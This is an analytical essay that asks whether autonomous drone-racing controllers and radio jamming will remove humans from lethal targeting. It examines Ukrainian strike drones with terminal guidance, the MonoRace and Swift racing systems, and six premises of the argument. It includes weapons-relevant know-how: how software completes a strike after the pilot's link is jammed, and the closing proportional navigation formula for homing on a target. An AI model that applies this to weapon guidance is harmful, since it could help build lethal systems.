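# Autonomous drone racing, jamming and the removal of humans from lethal targeting

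## The argument that flying skill and jamming will remove humans from targeting

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft, usually with four propellers, whose pilot wears goggles showing live video from a camera on its nose. A strike drone carries an explosive to a target and usually destroys itself there. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, the most common strike drone is an FPV drone with a warhead. Pilots steer these weapons by radio, and both armies jam the radio by transmitting noise strong enough to drown out the signal. Engineers have also trained software to race FPV drones, and in April 2025 one program beat human champions. Some analysts conclude from the jamming and the racing software's success that humans will no longer take part in decisions to kill.

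A pilot several kilometres away may be diving an FPV drone at a truck when, some 300 metres short of it, the video feed breaks up and does not come back. The drone is still flying, which raises the question of who or what finishes the attack.

When a basic model loses its link, nothing takes over from the pilot. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) describes six months as a volunteer in a Ukrainian strike-drone team. Pilots who expected to lose the link near the ground would sometimes climb, point the drone at the target and hope that inertia would carry it there. They lost much of their precision this way when the target was a doorway or a cellar entrance.

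On newer models, software can do the job. It locks onto the image of a target and can keep the drone flying towards it after the pilot loses contact. Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, quotes a pilot with the call sign Mex, who had attacked what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. Without the extra guidance, Mex said, "we simply could not hit it."

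The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one such handover in more detail, this time against a building. Russian jammers had already stopped two attempts with ordinary strike drones near Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. For the third, a pilot called Lipa flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Lipa's navigator, Bober, compared the camera image with a digital map and agreed that they had the right building. Lipa then flipped a switch to hand over control. The drone lost its link on the way down but carried on and exploded against an outer wall. It was unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone inside.

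Lipa and Bober chose the building, and software flew the last stretch. Once the link had dropped, nobody could have called the attack off.

### Two radio signals and a racing hobby

An ordinary FPV drone needs two radio signals. The control signal carries the pilot's stick movements to the drone, and the video signal carries the camera's picture back to the pilot's goggles. The pilot can't steer the drone if the control signal is lost, or see where to steer it if the video is lost. Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, considers video an acute weak point for both armies, whereas interference with the control signal has not disabled Ukraine's small-drone fleet.

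Even without jamming, the signal tends to fade just when the pilot needs it most, because as a drone descends, hills, trees and buildings come between it and a pilot who may be 10 kilometres away. Jammers make this worse because armies place them around the most valuable targets, such as command bunkers, artillery and air-defence vehicles.

Before the war, Jajcay writes, hobbyists flew FPV drones in aerobatic displays and in races through obstacle courses, and they wanted agility far more than ease of use. As a result, the drones are unstable and cannot really hover or linger over a target, and a pilot may need months to become highly proficient. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, both armies began using FPV drones on the battlefield in late 2022 and depended on them by 2023. Some scout or drop munitions instead of crashing into a target, so an FPV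 drone is not always a strike drone. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, puts Ukrainian production in 2025 at 4.5 million.

This ancestry makes a race look relevant to a war. The champion in Abu Dhabi and the soldier in Donbas fly closely related drones and wear the same kind of goggles.

### The functions of an attack

"Autonomous" is a poor word for a whole drone, because an attack consists of several jobs and a machine may do only some of them. The table lists eight of these jobs and shows how they were divided between people and machines at Borysivka.

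| Function | What it involves | Who or what did it at Borysivka |
|---|---|---|
| Flying | Keeping the drone in the air and making it turn, climb and dive | Lipa, then software |
| Navigating | Getting to the area of the attack | Lipa, with Bober |
| Finding | Noticing something that might be a target | The crew of a surveillance drone |
| Identifying | Working out what it is | Lipa and Bober, from image and map |
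| Selecting | Settling on this particular object or person as the one to attack | Lipa and Bober, on an assigned mission |
| Approaching | Steering onto the selected target | Software |
| Striking | Hitting the target and setting off the explosive | The drone, on impact |
| Aborting | Breaking off before impact | Nobody, once the link had dropped |

Engineers automate these jobs one at a time, and often sell them as separate products. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes modules made of a compact chip, software and sometimes a camera, which fit onto anything from a small FPV drone to a gun turret on a ground robot. One module may recognise objects while another navigates. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes one that handles only the final approach. The pilot flies almost all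 the way, puts a cursor on a vehicle or building in the video, and approves the attack. This step is called target lock, and the software that then guides the drone to the target is called terminal guidance.

Other products automate different tasks. Russian drone specialists say that an autopilot on the Tyuvik, a Russian drone, navigates by comparing camera images with a stored map, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. X-Drone, another Ukrainian company, has trained software to find, identify and hit a stationary object such as an oil tank with no pilot at the controls. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, called the general state of the technology "task-level autonomy".

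The jobs are less separate in practice than they are in the table. Mex's guidance system had been trained on examples of cars and motorcycles. If he set his mark while a car was still two or three kilometres away, the system would adjust to the car by itself. This helps the pilot aim when there is only one car on the road, but if two cars are side by side, the software might in effect choose which one to destroy, and the pilot might never notice.

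Aborting is the one task that software does not take over by default when jamming cuts the radio link. In a NORDA field test, a pilot twice let the software dive at a moving car and took back control just before impact, which he could do because his radio worked. Without the link, the software would still carry out the approach, but it would break off only if a programmer had written in a condition for doing so.

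### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and campaigners usually discuss this in terms of a "loop", but they do not always use the term consistently. The term is clearer when it refers to two of the functions, selecting and aborting.

A human is in the loop when the weapon cannot strike until a human has selected the target. A human is on the loop when software selects and strikes targets by itself while a human watches and can abort. A human is out of the loop when software selects and strikes targets and nobody can abort, either because nobody is watching or no signal can reach the weapon.

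By this test Lipa was in the loop. The New York Times describes the standard as a trained human approving every target, "ideally with the power to abort". The Borysivka strike shows why that power is only an ideal, because a human made the decision and could not then reverse it. How much this matters depends partly on how long the drone flies alone. NORDA's early modules could take control 400 metres from the target, and by summer 2025 its modules could do so from 2,000 metres. At an assumed 100 kilometres an hour, that lengthens the unsupervised part of the flight from about 14 seconds to 72, which is enough time for a bus to pull up beside the targeted truck.

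The usual definition of an autonomous weapon system also depends on whether the system selects its own targets. As CSIS reports it, the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 applies the term to a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition covers a drone that picks its own targets but not one that completes an attack on a building its pilot has marked, whether or not a human can still stop the drone.

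### The six premises

Bunker and Bunker (2026), in *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack*, compare the April 2025 race to AlphaGo's defeats of human Go champions and say it has consequences for armed drones everywhere. Earlier, in 2023, researchers in Zurich had reported that their drone beat human champions on an indoor course. After that report, an article excerpted on the blog Isegoria suggested that a sufficiently skilled AI might remove the risk from jamming and let fleets of FPV drones attack at once with no human operators. The full argument needs six premises.

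1. Machines outfly the best humans while using only the sensors on board. The last condition matters, since a drone that depended on cameras around the racing hall would prove little about a battlefield. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, calls the Abu Dhabi victory the first by an AI-controlled drone over a human pilot in an international competition. A human narrowly won the following season's final, as Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, reported.

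2. The skill carries over to weapons. Some of the people and suppliers certainly do. The arms maker Anduril founded the AI Grand Prix, a race with no human pilots in which each drone has one camera and no position data, and the prizes include a job at Anduril. Neros, which builds the drones for it, was one of the two top scorers in a round of a Pentagon competition for cheap drones, according to Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*. But a shared supplier is no evidence that racing software can fly a combat mission. Davide Scaramuzza, whose laboratory built the Zurich drone, said that it worked only on a racing track whose map it knew perfectly.

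3. Jamming breaks the link at the moment of attack. Jajcay kept count, and enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of his team's sorties. That was one team in one hot sector, in 2024 and 2025. The premise also says something about timing: a link that failed at random points along the route would be a nuisance, whereas one that fails in the final dive creates a demand for software to finish the job.

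4. Ways of keeping the link do not suffice. There are several. Armies can move to frequencies that the enemy's jammers do not cover, make the signal hop between frequencies, or hover a second drone in between as a relay. They can also replace radio with a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone and that no jammer can touch. Jajcay's objections to the cable were that it snags, that it keeps the drone from circling or doubling back, and that 10 kilometres of it roughly doubled the price.

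5. Letting machines finish attacks leads to letting them choose targets. One route runs through jamming itself. Terminal guidance helps only if the pilot still has a picture at the moment of target lock; Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* notes that a drone which loses its connection too early may never reach that stage. If jammers reach further out, the handover has to come earlier, perhaps before the pilot can tell a tank from a tractor, and then software must do the identifying and selecting if anything is to do it. Another route is the shortage of pilots. The founders of Remānguys, a Czech team in Anduril's race, told Brejlová, in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, that they had begun by asking how pilots could work from farther away and ended up thinking it best to leave the pilot out altogether.

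6. Doctrine and law do not stop this. Ukraine has said that a human must make any decision to strike, Hunder writes, but binding international standards on such weapons barely exist. CSIS adds that Ukraine has no formal legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon system. The premise can come true in two ways: no rule forbids the step, or a rule forbids it and armies take the step anyway.

People who accept the fifth premise are likely to cite a strike in July 2026, when Russian drones hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage and found a camera and a small Nvidia computer but no antenna for contact with an operator, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times. They believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station, where it picked its final target, for instance propane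 tanks, by itself. If they are right, software chose the object to hit, but a human had already chosen the place.

The premises need different kinds of evidence. Races, flight tests and sortie records can show whether machines outfly humans, whether the skill transfers and how often jamming cuts the link. Whether the ways of keeping a link "suffice" is partly empirical, but it also depends on an army's supplies. An army short of cable may judge differently from one with plenty, even on the same facts. The step from finishing attacks to choosing targets is a forecast about incentives. Ukrainian officers told CSIS that they want as much autonomy as possible everywhere except in the decision to engage, and the forecast is that pressure will gradually remove that exception. The sixth premise is about norms, specifically what the rules require and whether armies at war will follow them.

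The conclusion depends on some of the six more than others. Jamming and the shortage of pilots could remove humans from targeting even if nothing learned from drone racing were ever used in a weapon, because steering onto a truck that a pilot has already marked does not obviously require a champion racer's skill at cornering. Racing skill could not remove humans by itself, since with a perfect link to the drone, an army could let software do all the flying while a human still chose every target.

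## How learned controllers came to beat champion drone pilots

In late 2019 a drone from the Micro Air Vehicle Laboratory (MAVLab) at Delft University of Technology won a championship for autonomous drones and then raced a human professional, Gabriel Kocher. The drone took 11 seconds to complete the course and Kocher took six (Fortune, 2019). Even so, autonomous drones had improved greatly since their first competition in 2016. The top speed there was 0.6 metres per second, which is slower than walking, according to *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), the MAVLab team's account of its later work. In April 2025 the laboratory's drone won a knockout tournament against human champions in Abu Dhabi.

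The first premise allows the machine only the sensors on board, so speed alone would not satisfy it. Some drones had matched an expert's pace before 2022, but they got their position from motion capture, in which cameras around the room track the drone precisely. Human pilots have no such help, so in a fair race the drone has to work out its position from its own sensors, and much of the engineering goes into that.

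### From camera image to motor command

MonoRace, the program that won in Abu Dhabi, is named for the drone's single (monocular) camera, which takes 90 pictures a second. The drone also carries an inertial measurement unit, a chip that measures acceleration and rotation at least 1,000 times a second.

The drone needs both its accelerometer and its camera. A program can estimate speed and position by adding up accelerations, but the errors add up too, so the estimate soon drifts. Pictures can correct the drift if they show something recognisable. At 100 km/h, though, the drone moves about 30 centimetres between pictures, and the motion blurs them.

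The gates are the recognisable things on a racetrack. A neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers adjusted during training, marks each pixel as gate or background. The team trained it on 500 real images and 3,500 artificial ones, made by pasting gates onto photographs of places such as warehouses and car parks. To save time, the network processes only the part of each picture where the next two gates should appear. Another routine fits straight lines to the edges of the marked area and takes the points where they cross as the gate's corners.

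The program can calculate the drone's position from four or more gate corners because it already has the size and location of every gate on the track. A gate that looks small is far away, and one that looks taller on its left side than on its right is at an angle to the camera. During MonoRace's fastest flight, 963 of 1,620 pictures contained enough corners, so the program could not calculate a position this way from about two-fifths of them.

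Engineers call the whole job of working out position, speed and attitude from the sensors state estimation. MonoRace does it with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a measurement. The filter uses each inertial reading to predict where the drone has got to. When the camera supplies a position, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards it. For a single coordinate the rule is:

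new estimate = prediction + K × (camera position − prediction)

K is close to 1 when the camera's figure is probably accurate, for instance because many corners of a nearby gate are in view, and close to 0 when it is probably inaccurate.

A second neural network flies the drone. It receives 24 numbers, including the drone's position relative to the next gate, its speed and tilt, and the position of the gate after that. It returns four numbers, one command for each motor. The network has three layers of 64 units and roughly 10,000 adjustable numbers, which is tiny for a modern neural network, and it runs 500 times a second on the drone's flight controller.

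Human pilots and most earlier racing programs set only the total thrust and the rates of rotation, and a conventional controller works out the motor speeds. MonoRace's network sets the motor speeds directly. According to ESA (2025), the European Space Agency had developed networks of this type to guide spacecraft, and it began working with the Delft laboratory because it wanted something cheaper than a spacecraft to test them on.

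### Training by reward

The Delft team trained the flying network by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in a simulator. At every step a formula awards the simulated drone points, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions which earned more points than expected become more likely. A typical formula looks like this:

reward = a × (d₁ − d₂) − b × θ − c × J − crash penalty

Here d₁ is the drone's distance to the centre of the next gate one step ago, and d₂ is its distance now. The angle between the camera's line of sight and the gate is θ, and J measures how abruptly the motor commands have changed. Engineers choose the weights a, b and c. The crash penalty applies only when the drone hits something.

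The drone learns to fly fast because it earns points for progress towards the gate. A simulated flight normally has a limited number of steps, so a drone that makes more progress in each step collects more points.

The angle matters because the simulator gives the network the drone's exact position. Without a penalty, the network might learn to fly through the gates sideways, which would work in simulation but not on a real drone, whose camera has to find the gates. In MonoRace the penalty starts only at 60 degrees, so the drone can still point its camera away from the gate in a tight turn.

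The team added the penalty for abrupt commands after one of its early networks overheated the motors by switching them almost entirely between minimum and maximum. The reward weights also determine how much risk a network learns to take. For M17, one of the networks that flew in Abu Dhabi, a metre of progress earned one point and a crash lost ten. Hitting a gate also ended the simulated flight, so the network could earn no more points. MonoRace's full formula has a few extra terms, including a bonus for passing a gate and a deduction for passing it off-centre.

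None of this takes much computing. The University of Zurich team behind Swift, an earlier racing drone, simulated 100 drones at once for a total of 100 million steps, which took one workstation 50 minutes.

### Planned paths and the reality gap

Before learned controllers, engineers generally calculated the fastest path through the gates and had a second program steer the drone along it. No controller can beat that path if the calculation describes the drone correctly. Song and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023), and the learned controller, trained by reinforcement learning, won. They attributed the win to a better objective rather than better optimisation. A path-following program steers the drone toward its path even when the air or a weak battery has made that path a bad one, whereas a reward for progress lets the controller take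 another line.

The Zurich researchers found something similar in simulation. With perfect position data and simple aerodynamics, following a planned path gave the fastest lap. When they added realistic sensor errors or realistic aerodynamics, the same method could not complete a single lap. Reinforcement learning alone was not enough either, since two learned controllers that had no data from real flights failed under the same conditions.

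Controllers trained in simulation failed on real drones because of the reality gap, the difference between a simulator and the physical world. MAVLab had also encountered this problem. The laboratory first trained its networks to copy mathematically optimal solutions, and they flew perfectly in simulation but crashed real drones. "No matter how much we improved the model, this reality gap always remained," Robin Ferede, a member of the team, told ESA.

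The Delft team stopped relying on a single model of the drone. At the start of each simulated flight, the simulator draws new values for about 30 of the drone's properties, such as propeller thrust, drag and the delay before a motor responds. For most of the networks, these values could be as much as 40 or 50 percent above or below the measured ones. A controller that depended on the peculiarities of one simulated drone would soon crash another, so training favours controllers that can fly a range of drones. The team hopes the real drone falls within that range. MonoRace completed its fastest lap even though the measured forces and motor speeds sometimes differed from the model by 30 percent or more.

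A controller that has to cope with weak motors flies more slowly, because it can't assume that it has strong ones. The simulator was also still a poor predictor of crashes. Bahnam and colleagues ran 100 simulated flights with each of their networks, and the simulated times closely matched the real ones, but the crash rates did not. The simulator varied the drone's properties but did not accurately reproduce errors in the drone's estimate of its own position.

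### Swift's races in Zurich

One of the two learned controllers that failed in the Zurich simulations had trained on randomly varied drones. The team behind Swift therefore measured the differences between simulation and reality directly. They flew the drone for about 50 seconds while motion capture recorded its position. They compared this record with the drone's own estimate to find how the estimate drifted at speed, and with the simulator to find which forces it had missed. They then added both kinds of error to the simulator and trained the controller for another 20 million steps.

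In 2022 Swift raced three human champions on an indoor track with seven gates and a 75-metre lap. The pilots had a week to practise. The first drone to finish three laps won, and if both crashed, the one that had got farther won. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, a former Drone Racing League world champion, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper.

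Swift won 15 of the 25 races. If each race had been a coin toss, it would still have won 15 or more about one time in five, so the lap times are better evidence of its advantage. The researchers logged more than 300 laps for each contestant, and Swift's were faster on average and varied less. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than any human's. Swift lost only two of its ten lost races because it was slower. In the other eight, it hit a gate or its opponent.

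Some of Swift's lead came from the hardware. Swift responded to sensor input in about 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 milliseconds for expert pilots. It also had inertial sensors to measure the drone's acceleration, which a pilot standing beside the track can't feel. The pilots had a better camera, which captured four times as many images per second.

During the races, Swift used only its onboard stereo camera, inertial unit and computer. But its builders had needed motion capture to prepare it, on a track in their own flight hall. When TU Delft announced its own victory, it also said that the researchers in Zurich had controlled the conditions, the hardware and the track.

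### Abu Dhabi, April 2025

In Abu Dhabi, the organisers controlled all three. The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League and the Drone Champions League held the event on 11 and 12 April 2025, in a 100-by-30-metre hall without motion capture. They supplied the drones, which weighed just under a kilogram, and allowed no outside positioning aid at any stage. Teams could not measure the track precisely. *Science Robotics* published the MonoRace paper in October 2026, and DeGeurin's article about it wrongly dates the race to November 2025.

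The course had 11 square gates with openings 1.5 metres wide, and a race was two laps. At one point a drone had to fly through an upper gate, then dive and fly back through another directly below it. Fourteen teams qualified for the finals week and the top four advanced, according to TII's *A2RL X DCL Autonomous Drone Championship advances global expertise*, an account from the organisers' side.

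MonoRace's best time was 16.56 seconds, with a top speed of 28.23 metres per second, or just over 100 km/h. It won the time trial for machines, a drag race and the tournament against humans. In a race between four machines it came third, because it could not detect other drones and flew into one while lapping it.

The team trained a series of control networks during the event and named each after its best time in seconds, from M16 to M23. M23, the slowest, was the most reliable and succeeded in 38 of 43 flights. M17, which won the time trial, succeeded in five of seven. For the later heats against humans, the team retrained M17 into the faster M16. They gave up some of the safety margin by varying several of the simulated drone's properties less widely in training.

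Both of M17's crashes happened because the drone turned so hard and shook so much that it exceeded its accelerometer's limit of 16 times the force of gravity, and the accelerometer began to give wild readings. The Kalman filter treated these as real movement, and within moments the estimated position was far from the true one. The team wrote a check that compared each reading with what a model of the drone predicted, and used the prediction if the two differed too much. M17 crashed in two of four flights without the check and then completed all three with it, though seven flights are too few to give a reliable crash rate.

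The camera's cables also bent under acceleration and touched other electronics, and the interference ruined between 8 and 75 percent of the pictures in ten recorded flights. The drone could still complete the course with half its pictures corrupted. On the worst flight, it covered more than 25 metres without a valid picture, passed through one gate and hit the next. Crashes often shifted the angle of the camera's flexible mount slightly. An error of two degrees misplaces a gate ten metres away by about 35 centimetres, so the team would fly a lap with one of the safer networks and adjust the assumed angle until the predicted gates lined up with those in the pictures.

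In all these cases the drone had lost track of where it was, so the network that flew it seems to have been the more reliable part of the system.

The tournament itself was odder than the headlines suggested. Bahnam and colleagues reproduce the organisers' times for the heats that MonoRace flew:

| Round | MonoRace | Human opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | 17.18 s | Vicent, no time |
| Semi-final | 16.59 s | Killian, no time |
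| Final | No time | Yuki, no time |

A cross marks each missing time, which presumably means the drone did not complete the course. If so, no human finished a heat against MonoRace, and neither drone finished the final.

Neither drone has a time for the final, and it is unclear how the organisers decided it. Bahnam and colleagues write that their drone beat all three champions but do not explain the result. TII says the drone outpaced a human pilot. Ferede told ESA that it "crossed the finish line first", which is hard to reconcile with the missing times. Both drones may have crashed after MonoRace had got farther, which would have won it the race under the Zurich rules, or the timing equipment may have failed. The organisers gave MonoRace the win, but until someone publishes the ruling, the final is weak evidence of anything else.

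Even leaving aside the final, MonoRace was faster than the human pilots. Its semi-final time was two and a half seconds quicker than the fastest human time in the knockout heats, 19.14 seconds, which was set in a race between the two losing semi-finalists. That is a large margin over two laps, even if some of the humans were flying cautiously.

The Delft result also came from only one machine. Programs from KAIST, a South Korean university, and the Czech team Fly4Future have no recorded times in their quarter-finals and lost to humans who took 24.07 and 23.06 seconds. Another group has since come close to the Delft result. Bosello and colleagues (2026), in *On Your Own*, reported that their drone matched professional pilots, including in a hall with no tracking equipment.

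### The 2026 rematch

The league returned to Abu Dhabi on 21 and 22 January 2026 and again limited drones to one forward-facing camera and an inertial unit. This time TII Racing, the team of a research institute in Abu Dhabi, flew the fastest lap on an empty track, finishing in 12.032 seconds to MAVLab's 12.832, according to DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026). TII Racing then met Minchan Kim, a South Korean world champion, in a best-of-nine match.

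Kim won 5 to 4. In the early heats he often let the autonomous drone take the lead and flew clean, controlled laps behind it. As the match went on, the drone began to crash. With the score tied at four wins each, it clipped a gate in the last heat and could not recover.

Kim fell but "was able to recover," Aaesha Al Shehhi, a senior researcher at the institute, told Dajani after the match. Swift was also weak at this in 2022 because its training never included recovering from a collision, while human champions can hit something at full speed and fly on if the drone still works. Al Shehhi also said that unfamiliar lighting could affect the camera and that turbulence from a nearby drone could disrupt the sensors.

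The 5 to 4 score shows that the fastest machine in the field could lose to a human who made fewer mistakes, and that the machines were still unreliable after another year of work, though it can't show which of the two opponents was better. Earlier the same day, four autonomous drones had started a race together. Two hit gates almost at once, a third spiralled off the course and one finished.

### Racing in a crowd

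A drone controller trained alone does not learn to avoid other drones. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) simulated a race in which four copies of a solo-trained controller started side by side. All four headed for the same racing line, and the chance of a collision at the first gate was 85 percent.

The researchers, from the University of Zurich and Google DeepMind, trained a new controller in simulated races against a changing set of opponents. Some opponents were earlier versions of the controller, and others had learned in different ways, including alone. The simulator modelled the air pushed down by a drone's propellers, which can knock another drone off course. In 64,000 simulated four-drone races, drones with the new controller averaged 4.96 seconds a lap, only 0.03 seconds slower than the solo-trained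 drones, most of which failed to finish.

The team then raced real drones against Marvin Schaepper, by then a five-time Swiss champion, on a seven-gate, 75-metre circuit from the earlier Zurich studies. Neither side crashed when flying alone. The machine's best time for three laps was 16.065 seconds, and Schaepper's was 17.109.

Racing against opponents affected Schaepper far more than it affected the machines. In five one-against-one races, the machine always finished, while he completed 53.33 percent of the course on average before crashing out. When he raced three machines at once, the machines completed 91.67 percent on average and he completed 58.33 percent. Geles and colleagues attribute this to pressure, saying that Schaepper was usually behind, took bigger risks to catch up, and hit gates or lost control. The same may have happened to the human pilots who have no times in Abu Dhabi,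 but nobody has published an analysis of those crashes.

Only four races pitted three drones against one, all with Schaepper as the pilot, so a single early crash changes his average a lot. A bigger limitation is that the autonomous drones received their own position from motion capture, along with the positions and speeds of all the other drones, while Schaepper had only the view from his drone's camera. The experiment therefore can't support the part of the premise about onboard sensors.

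Access to accurate positions helps to explain why the machine was the steadier racer in Zurich and the human was in Abu Dhabi. In Zurich the machines always had accurate positions. The TII drone had only one camera and an inertial unit, as MonoRace had, and most of MonoRace's recorded crashes began with a bad estimate of the drone's position. Most likely, learned controllers now fly better than any human when they have accurate positions, while drones that must find their own position are faster than champions but crash too often to beat them dependably.

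### Superhuman on a known course

MonoRace relied on a map of the course, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powering racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reported that it won without a preloaded one. The program worked out the drone's position by comparing the gates in the picture with their known coordinates, and could not have done so without those coordinates. The teams had received maps of the track in advance, according to *Autonomous Racing League 2025 (A2RL)*, a page by MRS, a Czech robotics group that took part. MonoRace's flying network was also trained only in a simulated version of the race hall, with the gates in the same places.

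Human racers also learn a course by heart, so this isn't cheating. But a champion can fly a different course the next day, while such a controller may fail on one it has not trained on. MonoRace also depends on the shape of the gates, because it finds corners by looking for the straight sides of a rectangle. Bahnam and colleagues note that humans adapt to gates of other shapes with no training.

In drone racing, "superhuman" means only that a machine flies faster laps than the best human pilots on a course whose layout its builders had before the start. MonoRace did this in April 2025 with one camera and an inertial unit, so the first premise is true in that sense.

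## Which racing skills carry over to weapons

The second premise is that what machines have learned in racing will carry over to weapons. That could happen through the control software, the small computers that run it, or the people who write it, and the evidence differs for each. The software is the least ready for use in weapons, because MonoRace and Swift flew with a map of every gate, and an attacker seldom has a map of the targets.

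### Flying an unfamiliar course

Most racing controllers learn a single course, and even a small change to it can make them crash. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (Green, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that had mastered a figure-of-eight track. When one gate was added on the path it already flew, the drone cleared the new gate, then became unstable and crashed. Another controller, moved to a new track, turned right after the first gate and crashed, because its training track had turned right there. On 40 new tracks, controllers of this kind had a success rate of zero. Human pilots, even inexperienced ones, can usually get round a new track at the first attempt.

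The Zurich team's remedy was to train one controller on 96 varied simulated tracks at once. When the controller's score on a track stopped improving, the program tended to replace that track with a new one, making about 3,000 swaps in all. A generator made the new tracks by drawing a smooth closed curve and placing gates along it, which guarantees at least one sensible path. To compare methods, the team gave each controller 1 ÷ (fastest lap time) for a track it completed and zero for a crash, then averaged the results. Placing gates at random instead of along a curve roughly halved that average.

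The new controller succeeded in 69.8 percent of its attempts on the 40 tracks, compared with 2.4 percent for the best earlier method, but its laps were about 15 percent slower than those of controllers trained for one track. A real drone then completed all its laps on four tracks.

This is a large improvement, but the tracks were not entirely unfamiliar, since the generator that made the training tracks also produced 31 of the 40. In flight, the controller received the exact positions of the next two gates, and the real drone relied on motion capture and a workstation beside the track. A version that used camera images scored 60.8 percent in a simulator that drew the next gate brighter than the others. Green and colleagues have not yet tested moving gates or new kinds of obstacle.

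An army might tolerate a 30 percent failure rate that would ruin a racing team, since Jajcay's strike-drone team lost about the same share of its sorties to jamming.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles*, tested something closer to flying through a wood, with obstacles placed at random along fixed courses. Their drone carried a depth camera, which measures the distance to objects in view, and finished every real-world trial on three tracks at up to 8 metres per second (29 km/h). It too got its position from motion capture. In simulation, raising the number of obstacles between gates from two to five cut the success rate from 100 percent to 70–80 percent. Moving the gates by up to a metre cut it to 60–80 percent, and the team acknowledges that the controller fails on entirely new layouts.

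### Telling a target from its surroundings

Racing gates are very easy to see. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) needed only 200 hand-labelled photographs to train a network that detected plain orange gates almost perfectly. The Delft laboratory's dark blue and black gates, which stood near blue machinery, were harder. The team used 700 labelled photographs and 8,500 artificial ones for them, and the network still kept mistaking one part of the hall for a gate until someone covered it. Even these gates were squares of known size that nobody was trying to hide, whereas a soldier may park a truck under a camouflage net and put a decoy in the next field.

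The SkyDreamer program flew well despite these poor detections. Like MonoRace, it uses one network to mark the gate pixels, but a second network replaces all the other programs. This second network turns the marked picture, the drone's rotation and its motor speeds directly into motor commands. SkyDreamer completed all 75 laps on small tracks and succeeded in five of six flights on a larger one, where it reached 21 metres per second.

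Some of what SkyDreamer learned would be useful in a cheap weapon. In one flight a failing battery cut the motors' top speed by 30 percent, and the drone changed its path and finished. It also estimated the angle of its own camera as it flew, an angle that MonoRace's team had to correct by hand after crashes. But SkyDreamer had the position of every gate and the order in which to fly through them. A racing drone never has to work out whether a gate is the right kind of object, or which of two gates to go for. Racing therefore involves neither identifying nor selecting a target, the two functions that matter most for the argument about humans and targeting.

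Light causes trouble even indoors. The TII team raced in a hangar without tracking equipment and had to retune its gate detector because sunlight came through the windows. Adapting the detector to a new venue took only 80 hand-corrected images, but someone has to take them there first. The team also surveyed the gates to within a few centimetres. *On Your Own* reports that Minchan Kim, the champion who later won the 2026 rematch, was still faster under those conditions, averaging 5.80 seconds a lap to the machine's 6.02. None of these teams reports a flight through smoke or in darkness.

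Of the races, Anduril's AI Grand Prix came closest to using an unknown course. About 3,000 teams entered, and two rounds in a simulator reduced them to 15 for a semi-final in California. Brejlová reports that nobody knew beforehand exactly where the gates would be. A team from Kazakhstan sent its drone off at full speed, and it crashed into the frame of the first gate. The Czech team, Remānguys, had its drone find one gate and fly slowly through it before looking for the next, which one of the team's founders compared to a robot vacuum cleaner going round a flat. The team came ninth and qualified for the final.

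| Work | Gate positions | Source of the drone's own position | Real flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On Your Own* | Surveyed beforehand | Onboard sensors | 45 laps, 4 crashes |
| Verraest and colleagues | Mapped beforehand | Onboard sensors | 75 of 75 laps on small tracks, 5 of 6 flights on a large one |
| Green and colleagues | New layout, exact positions supplied | Motion capture | All laps on four tracks |
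| Sun and colleagues | Known, with obstacles in random places | Motion capture | All trials on three tracks |
| AI Grand Prix semi-final | Not known exactly | Onboard sensors | Slow, careful flying was enough for ninth of 15 |

The last row is the only one in which a drone had to work out its own position as well as find the gates, and there cautious drones beat at least some faster ones. Even this was an easier version of the problem, because the AI Grand Prix promised its entrants an indoor course with consistent lighting.

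The organisers planned the AI Grand Prix final for November 2026 in Columbus, Ohio, and no result seems to have been public by 5 December. Any result may be weak evidence of how the software would perform on unknown courses, because the *Official Rules* allow finalists to train it on the final course before race day.

### Hitting an object is easier than missing one

Although attacking otherwise looks harder than racing, the last few hundred metres of an attack are easier in one respect, because the drone only has to reach one object and doesn't have to survive.

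A racing drone has to know its own position to within a few tens of centimetres, or it hits a gate. A drone diving at a marked truck can do without a position. Sailors have long known that if another ship stays on the same bearing while it gets closer, the two will collide. A drone can use this deliberately by turning whenever the direction to the target starts to change. Missile engineers call the method proportional navigation:

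sideways acceleration = N × V × ω

Here V is the speed at which the drone closes on the target, and ω is the rotation rate of the line from drone to target, in radians per second. N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. A camera and a gyroscope can measure ω, and a rough estimate of V is enough.

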